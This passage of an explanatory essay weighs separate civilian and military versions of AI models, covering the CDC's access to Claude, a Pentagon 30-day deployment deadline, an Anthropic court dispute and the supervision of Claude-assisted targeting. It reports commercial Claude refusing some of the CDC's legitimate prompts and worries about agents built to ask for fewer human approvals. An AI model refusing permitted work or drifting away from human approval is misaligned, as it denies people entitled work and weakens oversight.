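A separate version also helps the government when commercial safeguards block its work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies so that the agency could use the model for its work. A safeguard that makes sense for the general public may hinder a laboratory that studies dangerous diseases, and giving the laboratory different terms needn't weaken the safeguard for anyone else.

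The AI Acceleration Strategy makes it harder to maintain separate civilian and military versions of a model. Hegseth wants the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. Developers then have a month to adapt a model for the military, while cloud companies and the Pentagon also test it. Developers could save time by designing the public model to meet military requirements from the start. There is no public evidence that any developer has loosened the restrictions on its civilian product for this reason, but the deadline would give them a motive.

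Influence can also run from the market to the military. Wei and Shu warn that armed forces may gradually adapt their practices to what a dominant supplier's model does easily. If developers learn from programmers to build agents that ask for fewer approvals, soldiers who receive the same agents a month later may get used to fewer approvals too.

### Why one dispute can't settle the question

The dispute involved one supplier, one government and a few powerful people who had quarrelled in public. A different defence secretary might have let the contract lapse, and a supplier with weaker finances might have given in. American supply-chain risk laws also shaped the outcome. The fight "could not take this shape" in Europe, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. European armed forces may still prefer permissive suppliers, especially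 as the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to defence, but they would have to put pressure on suppliers by other means. We also can't tell from this case what China or Russia demands from its developers, or whether those developers could refuse.

Published evidence doesn't yet allow the most important comparison, which is how closely programmers and soldiers supervise the same model. Anthropic has published how often programmers approve Claude's actions, interrupt it or switch off its permission prompts, but nobody has published how often officers in the Iran campaign rejected a target that Claude had helped to propose, or how long they took to decide. The court records detail the terms on which the military wanted to buy the model but contain almost nothing about how closely soldiers supervised it.
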